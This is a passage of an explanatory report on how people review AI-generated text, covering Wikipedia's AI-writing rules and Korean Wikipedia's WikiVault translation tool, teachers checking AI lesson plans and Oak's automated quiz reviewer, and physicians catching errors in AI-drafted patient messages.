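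This is one side's account, and nobody has measured how often such accusations are false. But someone accused of using a chatbot has almost no way to prove they didn't, while they can much more easily show that a cited page supports their sentence. That is a good reason for Wiki Education's practice of asking for the supporting passage rather than an admission of AI use.

The current rules give accused editors some protection. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models acknowledges that some people naturally write like an AI model. It requires more than stylistic signs to justify sanctions, and advises editors to consider whether the text follows the content policies and what else the person has recently written. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that the speedy deletion page also ruled out removal based on style alone. These safeguards depend on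 the editors who apply them, and a tag that contains only a link makes their reasoning harder to follow.

Style is a poor guide partly because people's idea of AI writing depends on what they expect to read. Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed students in Vermont, who thought AI writing was neutral and unemotional, whereas Wikipedia editors gave enthusiasm and a promotional tone as signs of AI. Each group was noticing text that seemed out of place in its own setting. Writing by newcomers who haven't yet learned the encyclopedia's style is therefore especially likely to look AI-generated to a Wikipedia editor.

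Relying on style also encourages people to disguise AI-written text. Editors collect their observations on a page called "Signs of AI writing", which warns that the signs are not conclusive. By November 2026 over 63,400 GitHub users had starred Humanizer, an add-on for AI agents that turns that page into a list of patterns to remove from a text. Humanizer can remove the promotional adjectives from the bridge article, but it can't make page 112 of the source support the article's claim. As more people use such tools, patrollers who judge by style will mainly catch people who didn't bother to disguise AI text and people who didn't use AI at all.

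Another objection is that a ban on AI text also removes accurate writing. Wiki Education's staff initially thought AI use was not necessarily a problem if the content was right, because other editors could improve the style. On that view, Wikipedia should judge every sentence by its cited source, regardless of who or what wrote it.

Supporters of the ban reply that nobody has time to judge every sentence. They argue that if most AI-written articles are as bad as those in the audit, an article's origin is a useful shortcut for judging its quality, and volunteers will do more good by writing new articles than by fixing these. In Adair's report, the editor Barkeep49 adds a reason that doesn't depend on error rates, saying it matters to Wikipedians that people write the encyclopedia.

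The practical argument weakens as AI models get better at following their sources, and the audit covers only text from 2025 and earlier. Finding out whether the shortcut still works would require a new audit, with a sample of human-written articles for comparison.

David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the ban was not strict enough, a view some editors share. The exception for translation lets errors in. 404 Media reported that AI translations had added false material to articles, and that some of these were by translators working with an organisation called OKA. OKA's representative, Zimmerman, said that errors "absolutely do occur", although translators have to check their work against the cited sources and senior editors review samples. Some of the problem cases came from people who had produced an unusual amount for the time they spent. OKA responded by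 requiring translators to run each finished draft through a second AI model to check for discrepancies.

AI might also make it easier to check articles that people wrote. The Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer asked GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, to look for errors in each day's featured article, which is supposed to be among the encyclopedia's best. It found 56 possible errors in a month, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*. Wiki Education is looking for a tool that would compare claims with their cited sources across the whole site. Such a tool could find the missing bridge on page 112 without anyone having to decide whether a person or a machine wrote the sentence, though it would need access to the book. Editors of the Korean Wikipedia have built their own AI editing tool.

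## Korean Wikipedia's own AI editing tool

Korean Wikipedia has roughly a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, by one editor's estimate. Each contributor therefore has about four times as many articles to look after as one on the English edition. Korean sources are scarce on many subjects, so editors often expand the encyclopedia by translating English articles. Older translation tools didn't help much, because they mishandled the code that Wikipedia uses for links, citations and information boxes, and mixed up the levels of politeness in Korean grammar.

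WikiVault, released in April 2025, uses an AI model to translate and draft articles. Its Wikipedia project page names Ted Yoo, a Korean Wikipedia editor, as the developer. Wikimedia Korea, an association that supports the encyclopedia's volunteers, helped fund and test it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo et al., 2026) examines the tool's first ten months. Yoo co-wrote the study, so it is not an outside evaluation, though it reports problems as well as benefits.

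### From an English article to a Korean one

Any registered editor can turn on WikiVault in their preferences. To translate, the editor selects all or part of an English article. The tool looks up Korean equivalents for the links and templates (reusable blocks of code, such as those behind information boxes). The AI model then translates the text, and the tool cleans up the code and shows the Korean version beside the English one. The editor can correct the text, preview the page, and save it as a draft or publish it immediately.

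WikiVault can also draft an article that has no English original. The editor supplies a title and a short description, and the tool then searches Google and writes a short text with citations. The editor approves or rejects each source with a button. In mid-2025, WikiVault used Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to *WikiProject Korea/WikiVault*, a set of notes in English by the Wikipedia editor grapesurgeon.

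The editor still has to check the translation, look up the sources and decide what Korean readers need to know. A notice tells users to verify the text, but nothing stops them from publishing it unread. English Wikipedia is stricter. Its LLM-assisted translation guideline allows an AI translation into an article only after someone skilled in both languages has confirmed that it is accurate and checked the sources. Until then, the translation must stay in a draft or on the editor's own pages, and the editor must label it.

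Every edit made with WikiVault automatically gets a public "wikivault" tag in the page's history, because Wikimedia Korea wanted to be able to trace the edits.

### What 55 editors produced

Song and colleagues interviewed ten WikiVault users for about an hour each and analysed Korean Wikipedia's edit logs from July 2024 to 23 February 2026. The tag let them count assisted edits directly instead of relying on an AI detector.

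| From May 2025 to February 2026 | With WikiVault | Share of Korean Wikipedia's total |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Text added | 220 million bytes | 27.0% |

That is an average of 138 new articles per user. Nearly 80% of users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried the tool. Almost all of them used it to translate. From July 2025, when the logs began recording which function people used, translation accounted for over 98% of assisted edits. The true share of AI-generated text on Korean Wikipedia must be somewhat higher than the table suggests, because text that people paste in from a chatbot doesn't get the tag.

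### Review falls behind

Editors differed in how much they checked before publishing. One compared the English article with translations from WikiVault and Google Translate. A second usually published at once and put the article on a personal list to review later. A third saw little need for a thorough review, because WikiVault's translations were hard to tell apart from that editor's own.

Korean Wikipedia already had a category for translations that nobody had reviewed, and volunteers sometimes held events to repair them. WikiVault increased the number of these articles without adding reviewers. One interviewee said 3,366 were still waiting, though Song and colleagues don't say how many of them came from WikiVault. If each took an hour to review, twenty volunteers each working three hours a week would need more than a year to finish, even if nobody added another article.

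The interviewees mentioned stilted phrases, passages that didn't fit together and drafts with unusable sources. Song and colleagues did not count the errors or compare articles with their sources, so their study can't show how common factual mistakes were. Figures from OKA, which pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI, give a rough idea of what reviewers face. Its founder reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text in 119 articles before publishing them. About three-quarters of the corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original articles. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

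OKA has an interest in showing that its process works, and its figures cover only the errors its translators noticed. 404 Media described an error they missed in a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France. The draft cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but the Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu looked up the page and found that it did not mention the family.

### Limits on output and limits on errors

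Korean editors first tried to increase reviewing by giving unreviewed WikiVault translations their own category and forming a team to work through them. When the backlog persisted, one editor feared that others would call for a complete ban on AI and proposed a milder measure. Each person's translations would be limited per day, and administrators could withdraw access from anyone who abused the tool. After a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit on each user's requests to WikiVault on 23 February 2026.

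Song and colleagues don't give the size of the limit, and their data ends on the day it took effect, so they can't show whether it reduced the backlog. Before then, about 20 people used WikiVault in a typical month and together created around 25 articles a day, slightly more than one each. A generous limit would therefore affect only the heaviest users.

One weakness of a daily limit is that WikiVault users get a new allowance every day, even if nobody has checked yesterday's articles. Under curl's limit on open pull requests, new work has to wait until the maintainers have dealt with earlier submissions. Korean Wikipedia could instead limit how many unreviewed articles each person may have, since the tag already shows who created them. That would give heavy users a reason to help with reviewing, although it might also tempt them to approve one another's work too easily.

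English Wikipedia blocks an OKA translator if another claim fails verification after they have received four justified warnings for such claims within six months. Their contributions can then be presumptively removed. The rule doesn't limit how fast careful translators work, but it depends on somebody checking enough citations to issue the warnings. Suppose a translator publishes 200 articles in six months and one in ten contains a bad citation. If volunteers thoroughly check one article in twenty, they will on average find only one of the 20 faulty articles, too few to trigger a block.

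### What happened to the articles after publication

To see how other editors treated WikiVault's output, Song and colleagues matched each assisted article with a similar one that nobody had edited with the tool. They matched 1,767 existing articles on age, topic, length, readership and recent editing, and compared each pair for four weeks before and after the first WikiVault edit. They matched 4,360 new articles with others from the same week that covered the same broad topic and also had an English counterpart, and followed the pairs for twelve weeks.

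Most articles on Korean Wikipedia get very little attention from editors. In a typical week before the WikiVault edits, people edited only about 1% of the existing comparison articles. People can read an article carefully without changing it, but the chance that anyone looks (*a*) must usually be low.

In the week after a WikiVault edit, an existing article had a roughly 10% chance of receiving a human edit, 8.2 percentage points higher than expected. The chance that somebody removed text was 5.4 points higher. Both differences had mostly disappeared by the fourth week. Translators probably made some of the extra edits themselves, but the study doesn't separate their later changes from other people's.

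New articles made with WikiVault were 13.6 percentage points more likely than the comparison articles to lose some text in the week they were created. The gap shrank to 2 points a week later and stayed below 1 point after that. This fits what some interviewees said about publishing first and tidying up afterwards, but it could also mean that other editors quickly removed mistakes. The new WikiVault articles were also 68% longer, so they had more text to cut.

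The new articles showed no clear sign of extra scrutiny after the first week. They were about 2 percentage points less likely than the comparison articles to receive a human edit in the week after creation, and later differences were small. After twelve weeks, they were still 65% longer. That would be encouraging if many people had checked them, but text can also survive because nobody reads it closely. By the twelfth week, the WikiVault articles were getting about half as many views as the comparison articles, so fewer readers could have noticed a mistake.

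The comparison also doesn't account for who wrote the articles. Veterans probably make fewer mistakes than other editors, and colleagues may check their work less. Three of the ten interviewees were "autopatrollers", trusted users whose edits the software automatically marks as checked. Automatic marking makes sense for text they write themselves, but it could also let a translation they haven't read go unchecked.

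According to the project page, the researchers planned to study whether people reverted WikiVault edits more often than other edits, and how the tool affected quality and sourcing. The study reports no revert rate, measure of accuracy or estimate of reviewers' time. It is good evidence that WikiVault increased output and created more reviewing work, but it can't show whether articles written with WikiVault were more or less reliable than others.

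### Judgments that came over with the text

Reviewers who compare a translation with the English original can find mistranslations, but not faults in the original. If the English article about the railway bridge cites a page that doesn't mention the bridge, a perfect translation will copy the false citation into Korean. Korean editors would have difficulty discovering this. One said that some of the cited books were hard to get in Korea, so "ultimately, you have to trust it". Another didn't usually question the references, believing that English Wikipedia's editors were well trained in judging sources. A reader who finds the same claim in both encyclopedias may take the match as confirmation, although nobody has checked the claim a second time.

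Other problems come from choices that are reasonable on English Wikipedia but wrong for the Korean edition. A Korean administrator said that calling an athlete "one of the world's best" could be acceptable in English with a source, but thought it broke Korean Wikipedia's neutrality rule. The same administrator had to correct Central Asian names whose spelling in English articles came from Russian instead of Uzbek or another local language. Another editor thought the English article on Malaysia was well written but might not match how Malaysians see their country or what Korean readers need. English articles also often assume background knowledge that Korean readers don't have.

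A reviewer has to know the Korean edition's own standards to catch these faults, because comparison with the original or its sources would not reveal them. The administrator had noticed that more editors were treating English Wikipedia's style and information boxes as the correct ones since WikiVault arrived. If that continues, *p* will fall for this kind of error, because reviewers will no longer recognize it as an error.

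The community responded by encouraging work that WikiVault can't do. After some editors worried that Korean Wikipedia might become a copy of the English one, volunteers organised an event to write about local subjects. One editor travelled to the historic cities of Gongju and Buyeo to take photographs and collect material. Another thought articles increasingly needed content unique to the Korean edition to earn its highest quality award. After WikiVault's release, editors added roughly as much text to articles with no English counterpart as before, so translation had not visibly displaced this work.

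### Legitimacy, limitations and legibility

Song and colleagues name three conditions that helped the community learn from the tool and adjust its rules. The first is legitimacy, which WikiVault had because it came from within the community and addressed a task editors already found burdensome. Its designer knew, for example, that the tool should leave some broken templates in place because an editor might need to create the missing Korean version. By contrast, in June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation had to pause a trial of AI-written article summaries within days, after many editors objected.

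The team did not ask permission beforehand and kept the project quiet until people could try it, because one member expected an exhausting argument about AI in general. They planned to withdraw the tool if the response was bad. According to grapesurgeon, almost everyone who replied to the first announcement was an administrator, and most simply thanked the developers. Editors who disliked the tool may have had less influence at this stage, and they are also missing from the study's interviews.

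Song and colleagues use "limitations" to mean the restrictions on who could use WikiVault at first. The developers made people switch it on in their preferences so that newcomers would not create a mass of articles for others to clean up. This probably helped keep the number of users small, but 55 people were enough to overload the reviewers.

The tag provides legibility, meaning that others can see when somebody has used the tool. This spares editors the investigations that sometimes lead to false accusations on English Wikipedia. The tag also let editors list the unreviewed articles, see the backlog grow and discuss a limit using actual numbers.

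But a tag records only where the text came from, not whether anyone has checked it. The study did not test whether the tag made other people look more closely. Tagging also works only while people use the official tool. Contributors can bypass the tag, and a strict daily limit could push the most productive ones towards ordinary chatbots. The count of tagged edits would then fall while the amount of AI-generated text stayed the same.

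### How far the Korean experience applies elsewhere

A much larger study of older technology suggests that the rise in output was not limited to Korea. In January 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation began adding Google Translate to its translation tool. Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, compared 90 language editions that gained access by August 2020 with 42 that did not. By the second half of 2020, the number of translated articles had risen by 139%. The share of translations that came from English Wikipedia grew from 68% to 81%, so other editions are probably importing its judgments too.

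Zhu and Walker also found that editors deleted a smaller share of translated articles than before, and they conclude that quality did not fall. But editors delete articles only for faults they notice, and reviewers with twice as many articles to check may have noticed fewer. The largest editions gained three to four times as many articles as mid-sized ones, and the quality of the translation software did not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the largest editions had more editors to correct the new text and work it into the encyclopedia. A small edition that copied WikiVault might run out of reviewers sooner than the Korean one did.

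Korean Wikipedia's results also come from experienced people doing translation, which is unusually easy to check. A translator has the original on the same screen and can compare the two sentence by sentence. An editor who asks AI for a new article has to find and read the sources before checking it. When one interviewee used WikiVault to draft an article on *gochujang-jjigae*, a Korean stew, the tool relied on blogs and columns that Wikipedia doesn't accept, and the editor had to search for sources again. Another interviewee often discarded such drafts because the references were unreliable.

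Newcomers might benefit more from the tool and also create more work. One told the researchers that without WikiVault he might have given up while learning Wikipedia's technical rules. He also had a mentor who recommended the tool and discussed his mistakes with him. If thousands of beginners used it without that support, the small group of veterans who were already behind on checking would have more to check.

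## Teachers reviewing AI-generated lessons

Korean Wikipedia's editors could at least see which articles came from an AI tool and how many had yet to be read. Teachers seldom have such a record of one another's work, and a teacher who asks a chatbot for a lesson may be the only adult to read the plan before it is used in class. Klein reports in *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans* (2025) that 38% of teachers in an American survey from autumn 2024 were using AI to plan lessons.

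A lesson can fail in many ways without containing a false statement. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that provides free teaching materials in the UK, checks the output of its AI lesson assistant, Aila, against 24 criteria. Clark, Henkel and colleagues list these in *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons*. The criteria include whether the lesson suits the pupils' age, whether the practice tasks test what the teacher has explained, and whether the final quiz covers the main points. Only one directly covers whether the answers are factually correct.

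Another criterion is whether the lesson names meaningful misconceptions. Learning Commons, which builds data and tools for educational software, warns that AI-generated lessons usually look reasonable but can be vague where the teacher needs to know the specific mistake pupils make. For example, a plan on adding fractions may say that some pupils find denominators confusing. It would be more useful to say that some pupils add the numerators and add the denominators, getting 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3.

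### Lessons that pass a fact check

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), Trust, Maloy and colleagues examined 310 lesson plans they had generated with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in August 2024. The plans covered the 53 topics of the eighth-grade civics course in Massachusetts, for pupils aged about 13. For each topic, the researchers asked for an ordinary lesson and a "highly interactive" one. They gave no further instructions because most of the ten history teachers they consulted would have written similarly brief requests. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 1.5 Flash, both far weaker than the models of late 2026.

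The researchers sorted the plans' 2,230 activities by Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used ranking of thinking tasks from lower-order (remembering, understanding and applying) to higher-order (analysing, evaluating and creating). Remembering accounted for 45% of the activities, understanding for 21% and applying for 24%, so about 90% called for lower-order thinking. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference to that share.

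A good lesson may spend most of its time on the basics, since pupils have to know what a veto is before they can judge whether presidents use it too often, so 90% of the activities weren't necessarily faulty. It is more worrying that at least 170 of the 310 plans had no higher-order activities in the lesson itself, since only 140 such activities were not homework or optional extensions.

In an AI-generated lesson on checks and balances, every statement about Congress, the president and the courts can be correct, while the pupils do nothing but listen, recall and write a short reflection. A teacher who checked only the facts would have no reason to reject the plan, because its weakness is in the activities. Some activities also told pupils to "analyze" something when the task only required them to explain it or apply what they had heard.

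A fact check can also miss omissions. ChatGPT's lesson plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability mentioned no women's rights or disability rights activists and left out the Americans with Disabilities Act. Weak teaching can go unnoticed too. If the final quiz, like the lesson, asks only for recall, pupils may do well and the teacher may conclude that the lesson worked.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Trust and colleagues classed a mock protest and a debate on an assigned issue as "apply", but another teacher might think that arguing a case requires evaluation. They settled differences by discussion, so the audit doesn't show how often they would have disagreed if they had worked separately. They also didn't classify any teacher-written lessons, so the audit can't show that the AI-generated ones were worse than usual.

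### From teachers' reasons to an automated reviewer

Aila builds a lesson step by step with the teacher, drawing on Oak's library of lessons by subject specialists. Its underlying model is GPT-4o, according to a UK government record, *Oak National Academy*. Oak used the same model for an automated reviewer that scores finished lessons. In its scores for 4,985 lessons, the weakness that stood out was that the wrong answers in multiple-choice quizzes were too easy to rule out. In *Auto-Evaluation*, Clark, Dowland and colleagues (2024) tested this finding against teachers' judgment.

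Twenty qualified teachers, all Oak employees with an average of 14 years' experience, rated questions from their own subjects and explained each score. A score of 1 meant the answer options were very different, and 5 meant they were so similar that a pupil would need to know the material. One teacher's ratings proved unreliable because Oak had not separated primary from secondary specialists when it handed out the questions. Excluding that teacher left 311 questions rated by 19 people.

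The table shows some of their reasons, with the average score of the questions concerned.

| Reason for the score | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right answer has the right tone | A question about a benefit of multinational food companies offers new jobs and three kinds of harm | 1.5 |
| The right answer repeats the question | A question on simplifying by factorisation has one answer that begins with "factorise" | 1.7 |
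| The right answer has a different structure | The Atacama Desert is known for "being" very dry, or for "its" rainforest, "its" mountains or "its" beaches | 1.9 |
| The answers share a theme | The edge of a circle is its circumference, radius, diameter or segment | 5.0 |
| The wrong answers reflect common mistakes | The main crop in early Virginia was tobacco, cotton, sugar or rice | 5.0 |

The first three questions would pass a fact check because their answers are correct, but a pupil who has never heard of the Atacama can still pick the odd one out.

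Clark and colleagues grouped the reasons behind the scores of 1, 3 and 5, and looked closely at questions where the teacher and the automated reviewer had differed widely. They then rewrote the reviewer's instructions to explain that good wrong answers should belong to the same category as the right one, have similar grammar and reflect mistakes that pupils really make. They also added sample questions with suitable scores. The automated reviewer could then apply a checklist based on the experience of 19 people to every quiz, however many teachers were using Aila.

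Even experienced teachers don't always apply such a checklist consistently. One teacher gave a 5 to a question about how Wordsworth portrays nature in a poem because all the answers had the same structure. But the right answer, "beautiful and restorative", was the only favourable one, which is the fault that drew the lowest average score elsewhere.

### What agreement of 0.32 means

With the new instructions, the automated reviewer's scores moved closer to the teachers'.

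| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Mean squared error | 3.83 | 2.95 |
| Same score as the teacher | 19% | 27% |
| Within one point of the teacher | 50% | 61% |
| Lower score than the teacher | 75% | 62% |
| Teachers' 1s that the reviewer also scored 1 | 78% | 78% |
| Reviewer's 1s that teachers also scored 1 | 19% | 22% |

The researchers calculated the mean squared error by squaring the gap between the two scores for each question and averaging the results. An error of 2.95 corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.7 points (the square root of 2.95), down from 2.0 but still large on a five-point scale. If teachers had used all five scores equally often, a program that gave every question a 3 would have had a mean squared error of only 2.0 without distinguishing good questions from bad ones.

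The chance-corrected scale, called quadratic weighted kappa, would give that program a zero. The formula is

agreement = 1 − (observed squared gap ÷ squared gap expected by chance),

where the second gap is the average that would result from shuffling the reviewer's scores at random among the questions. Perfect agreement gives 1. An agreement of 0.32 therefore means that the reviewer's disagreement with teachers was 68% as large as random shuffling would produce, compared with 83% before the change. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automatic essay marking, follows a convention that calls anything from 0.2 to 0.4 "fair".

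The last two rows of the table matter most for catching faults. Before the new instructions, the automated reviewer gave a 1, the lowest score, to 78% of the questions that teachers rated lowest. The new instructions did not raise that share and mainly made the scoring less harsh. The reviewer still gave a 1 about three and a half times as often as teachers did, and teachers scored nearly four-fifths of those questions higher. Some will have been 2s, which still indicate a weak question, but many were probably false alarms.

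Clark and colleagues prefer a strict reviewer to a lenient one because it flags more potential problems. That makes sense for Oak, which uses the scores to find weaknesses across thousands of lessons. A strict reviewer would suit an individual teacher less well, because each false alarm takes time to dismiss, and after enough of them the teacher may stop reading the warnings.

The improvement may also be smaller on new material, because the researchers measured it on the same 311 questions whose ratings had shaped the instructions. GPT-4o's strictness is mildly reassuring because the model was reviewing its own output, as many coding tools do. It could still have missed its own errors on other criteria, such as factual accuracy.

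Oak later also added the teachers' findings to Aila's instructions. Clark, Dowland and colleagues report in *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?* that the quiz questions improved, but they give no figures.

### How far teachers agree with one another

Whether 0.32 is a poor result depends on how well two teachers would agree. Oak didn't measure this because it only had time to have one teacher rate each question. The automated reviewer matched a teacher nearly as well as a colleague would if two teachers typically reach 0.35, but far less well if they reach 0.8. Getting second ratings for 100 of the questions would have required only five or six more ratings from each teacher.

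People can agree closely on some educational judgments. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) cites earlier work in which pairs of trained graders reached agreement of 0.79 to 0.83 on the same scale. But the graders were scoring students' answers to statistics problems, which is probably easier to standardise than judging how challenging a question is.

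In *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (2026), teachers assessed computer-generated questions, a task closer to Oak's. They usually agreed on whether a question could be answered and whether they would adopt it, but their chance-corrected agreement on both was low. The researchers attribute this partly to a known property of the statistic, which can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. They also acknowledge that such judgments are subjective and depend on a teacher's background.

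Suppose two teachers each read the same 100 questions and reject five. They have one rejection in common, and each rejects four questions that the other accepts. They agree on 92 of the 100, but they would have agreed on about 90 if each had rejected five at random, so their chance-corrected agreement is only 0.16.

The low figure is informative in this example because the two teachers agree about what is acceptable and mostly disagree about what to reject. Together they flag nine questions where one teacher would flag five. The second teacher nearly doubles the number of faulty questions caught if all nine have real faults, but mainly adds false alarms if the extra rejections are matters of taste. This difficulty isn't limited to schools, since physicians also disagree about what counts as a good answer. A group's catch rate has a clear meaning only for faults that experienced teachers would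 recognise once somebody pointed them out.

### Colleagues, chatbots and panels as reviewers

Trainee teachers often review one another's lesson plans in their courses. *Preservice teachers' perceptions of AI- and human-generated feedback on lesson plans* (Yang-Heim and Lin, 2026) compared this practice with review by ChatGPT at an American university. One group of trainees got feedback from fellow students and another got it from ChatGPT, in both cases on plans for guided reading, in which a teacher supports a small group of children as they read. The researchers analysed the reviews and surveyed the trainees, and found both advantages and disadvantages in the AI feedback.

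The comparison was quasi-experimental, so differences between the two groups of trainees could have affected the results. Reviews and survey answers can show what reviewers commented on and whether trainees trusted the advice, but not what share of the problems reviewers caught, unless someone has first identified the problems in each plan. Fellow trainees are also weak peer reviewers, because they have taken the same classes and are likely to overlook the same things. A chatbot may help them more than it would help a team of experienced teachers.

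In two randomised trials in English schools, teachers judged the quality of AI-assisted material. In the first, science teachers at 68 schools planned lessons for ten weeks in the summer of 2024. Those with ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week on planning, compared with 82 minutes for those who avoided AI, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* reports that a panel of science teachers ranked samples of the resources without knowing the project's purpose. There was no apparent difference in quality between the two groups' resources.

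The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports the second trial, which tested Aila with 464 primary teachers in autumn 2025. Teachers in the Aila group saved about 49 minutes a week, and independent teachers judged their resources to be no worse than the comparison group's. This judgement is weak evidence about the quality of AI-generated lessons, because the Aila group used the tool for only about 7% of their lessons and the comparison group could use other AI tools.

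Both panels saw material that the first teacher had already had a chance to correct. The panels could show whether one group's resources were better overall, but not how many AI errors the first teacher had removed or how many a colleague would have found in what remained. An occasional serious mistake would hardly affect a comparison of averages.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* also reports that Aila helped most with the workload of new teachers and those less confident in their subject or teaching knowledge. These teachers are probably also the least able to spot a weak explanation or a misconception the plan leaves out, so a second reader would be most useful to them. If a colleague took ten minutes to read each plan, the 49 minutes saved would cover four plans a week.

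### What popularity reveals about quality

Teachers were using strangers' lessons long before chatbots arrived. On Teachers Pay Teachers, the best-known American marketplace, they buy and sell plans, worksheets and quizzes. Trust and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of history teachers used material from the site. With so many users, one might expect sales and reviews to bring the best resources to the top.

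Expert audits give little reason for confidence in that process. Trust and colleagues summarise several, most of them from before AI-generated lessons became common. Auditors repeatedly rated the material low to moderate in quality and found that much of it did not match official curriculum standards. Harris, Archambault and Shelton found quality problems even in best-selling resources on American history. Another audit found that lessons on Martin Luther King and the civil rights movement lacked rigour and told the history misleadingly.

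High sales therefore don't guarantee a good lesson. But these findings can't show whether popular lessons are better than unpopular ones, because that requires experts to score both kinds without seeing their ratings. As Trust and colleagues describe them, none of the audits tests how closely ratings, downloads or comments match quality.

Downloads and ratings are probably only loosely connected to a lesson's quality. A download shows that somebody wanted the resource, perhaps before reading it. A rating may reflect whether the worksheet saved the teacher an evening's work or kept the class busy. Trust and colleagues also cite a study which found that teachers who adapted online lessons mostly adjusted them to their pupils' needs, interest and ability, and did not focus on improving the content. Thousands of teachers could use a lesson in this way without anyone checking whether it taught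 the subject well.

A written comment may be more useful than a rating because it can identify the fault and let the next teacher check it, but only if that teacher sees it. A chatbot writes a new lesson plan for each request, so the plan comes with no comments from other teachers. A teacher who finds a mistake has no shared page on which to warn others who asked for a lesson on the same topic.

### A trial that would measure the catch rate

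None of these studies measures how many errors in AI-generated lessons a network of teachers would catch. Strong evidence on AI in schools is scarce. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a collection of over 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. For American schools, it found no high-quality causal studies of students and very few of teachers.

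A suitable trial would begin with AI-generated lessons whose faults are known. Researchers could plant a wrong date in one, a quiz question with an obvious answer in another and a recall task labelled as analysis in a third, and leave other lessons sound. Several experienced teachers, working separately, would confirm beforehand that the planted faults mattered and that the sound lessons had no serious ones. This check would avoid counting differences of taste as errors.

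The researchers would then assign each lesson at random to one of four kinds of review:

- the teacher who plans to use it, working alone
- that teacher and one named colleague
- that teacher and three named colleagues, who don't see one another's comments
- that teacher and an existing online network, where anyone may comment but nobody has to

The second and third groups would show how much each extra reader adds. Comparing the named colleagues with the open network would help separate skill from attention. If three named colleagues caught 60% of the faults and a network of 5,000 members caught 15%, the most likely explanation would be that few members had looked at the lessons. The researchers should also count false alarms, record the minutes each reviewer spent, and report results separately for factual and teaching faults. They would have to reveal the planted errors before anyone taught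 the lessons.

The trial wouldn't need to be very large. If a teacher working alone catches 40% of the faults and adding a colleague raises this to 55%, about 175 faults in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number needed would be somewhat higher in practice, because faults in the same lesson, or seen by the same reviewer, aren't fully independent evidence.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a trial planned for English colleges from February to May 2027. Researchers will randomly select whole subject departments to receive guidance on using Copilot, and will assess the quality of lesson materials from about half the teachers. A later trial could build on this design by asking some departments to have a colleague read each AI-generated lesson before it is used in class, then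 comparing departments on the faults that remain and on what students learn.

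## Physicians reviewing AI-written clinical answers

Many patients can now message their doctor through a patient portal, a secure website linked to their medical record, and AI often drafts the reply. By 2025, more than 100 American health systems were using AI to help with these messages. As with an AI-generated lesson plan, usually only one professional reads the draft before it reaches the person who relies on it.

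### One physician and 18 drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how many errors a single physician catches when reviewing AI-drafted replies. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area edited drafts answering 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

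PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the text.

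Only five physicians noticed the problem with the reply about the child. The fault was an omission, so everything the reply said about stomach viruses could have been true. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, notes that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise that something is missing. That can't be the whole explanation, because most physicians also missed the misspelled drug name, which was on the page.

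In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate, and 80% said the drafts reduced mental effort. Biro and colleagues suggest that automation bias contributed, since most of the drafts were sound.

The experiment probably overstates how often a faulty draft would reach a real patient. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in trials at working clinics, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. The experiment also had no comparison group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the child's condition without a misleading draft.

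More recent experiments do not suggest that clinicians have become good at detecting AI errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. In a randomised trial published in April 2026, despite 20 hours of AI training, physicians who saw faulty AI recommendations were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group.

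Physicians seem to review drafts better when they can compare them with a record of what happened. In *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI-drafted notes and found one that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the one who kept it was the least experienced. A single error is weak evidence, but an invented splint should be easier to detect than a missing diagnosis because the physician can look for it in the patient's record.

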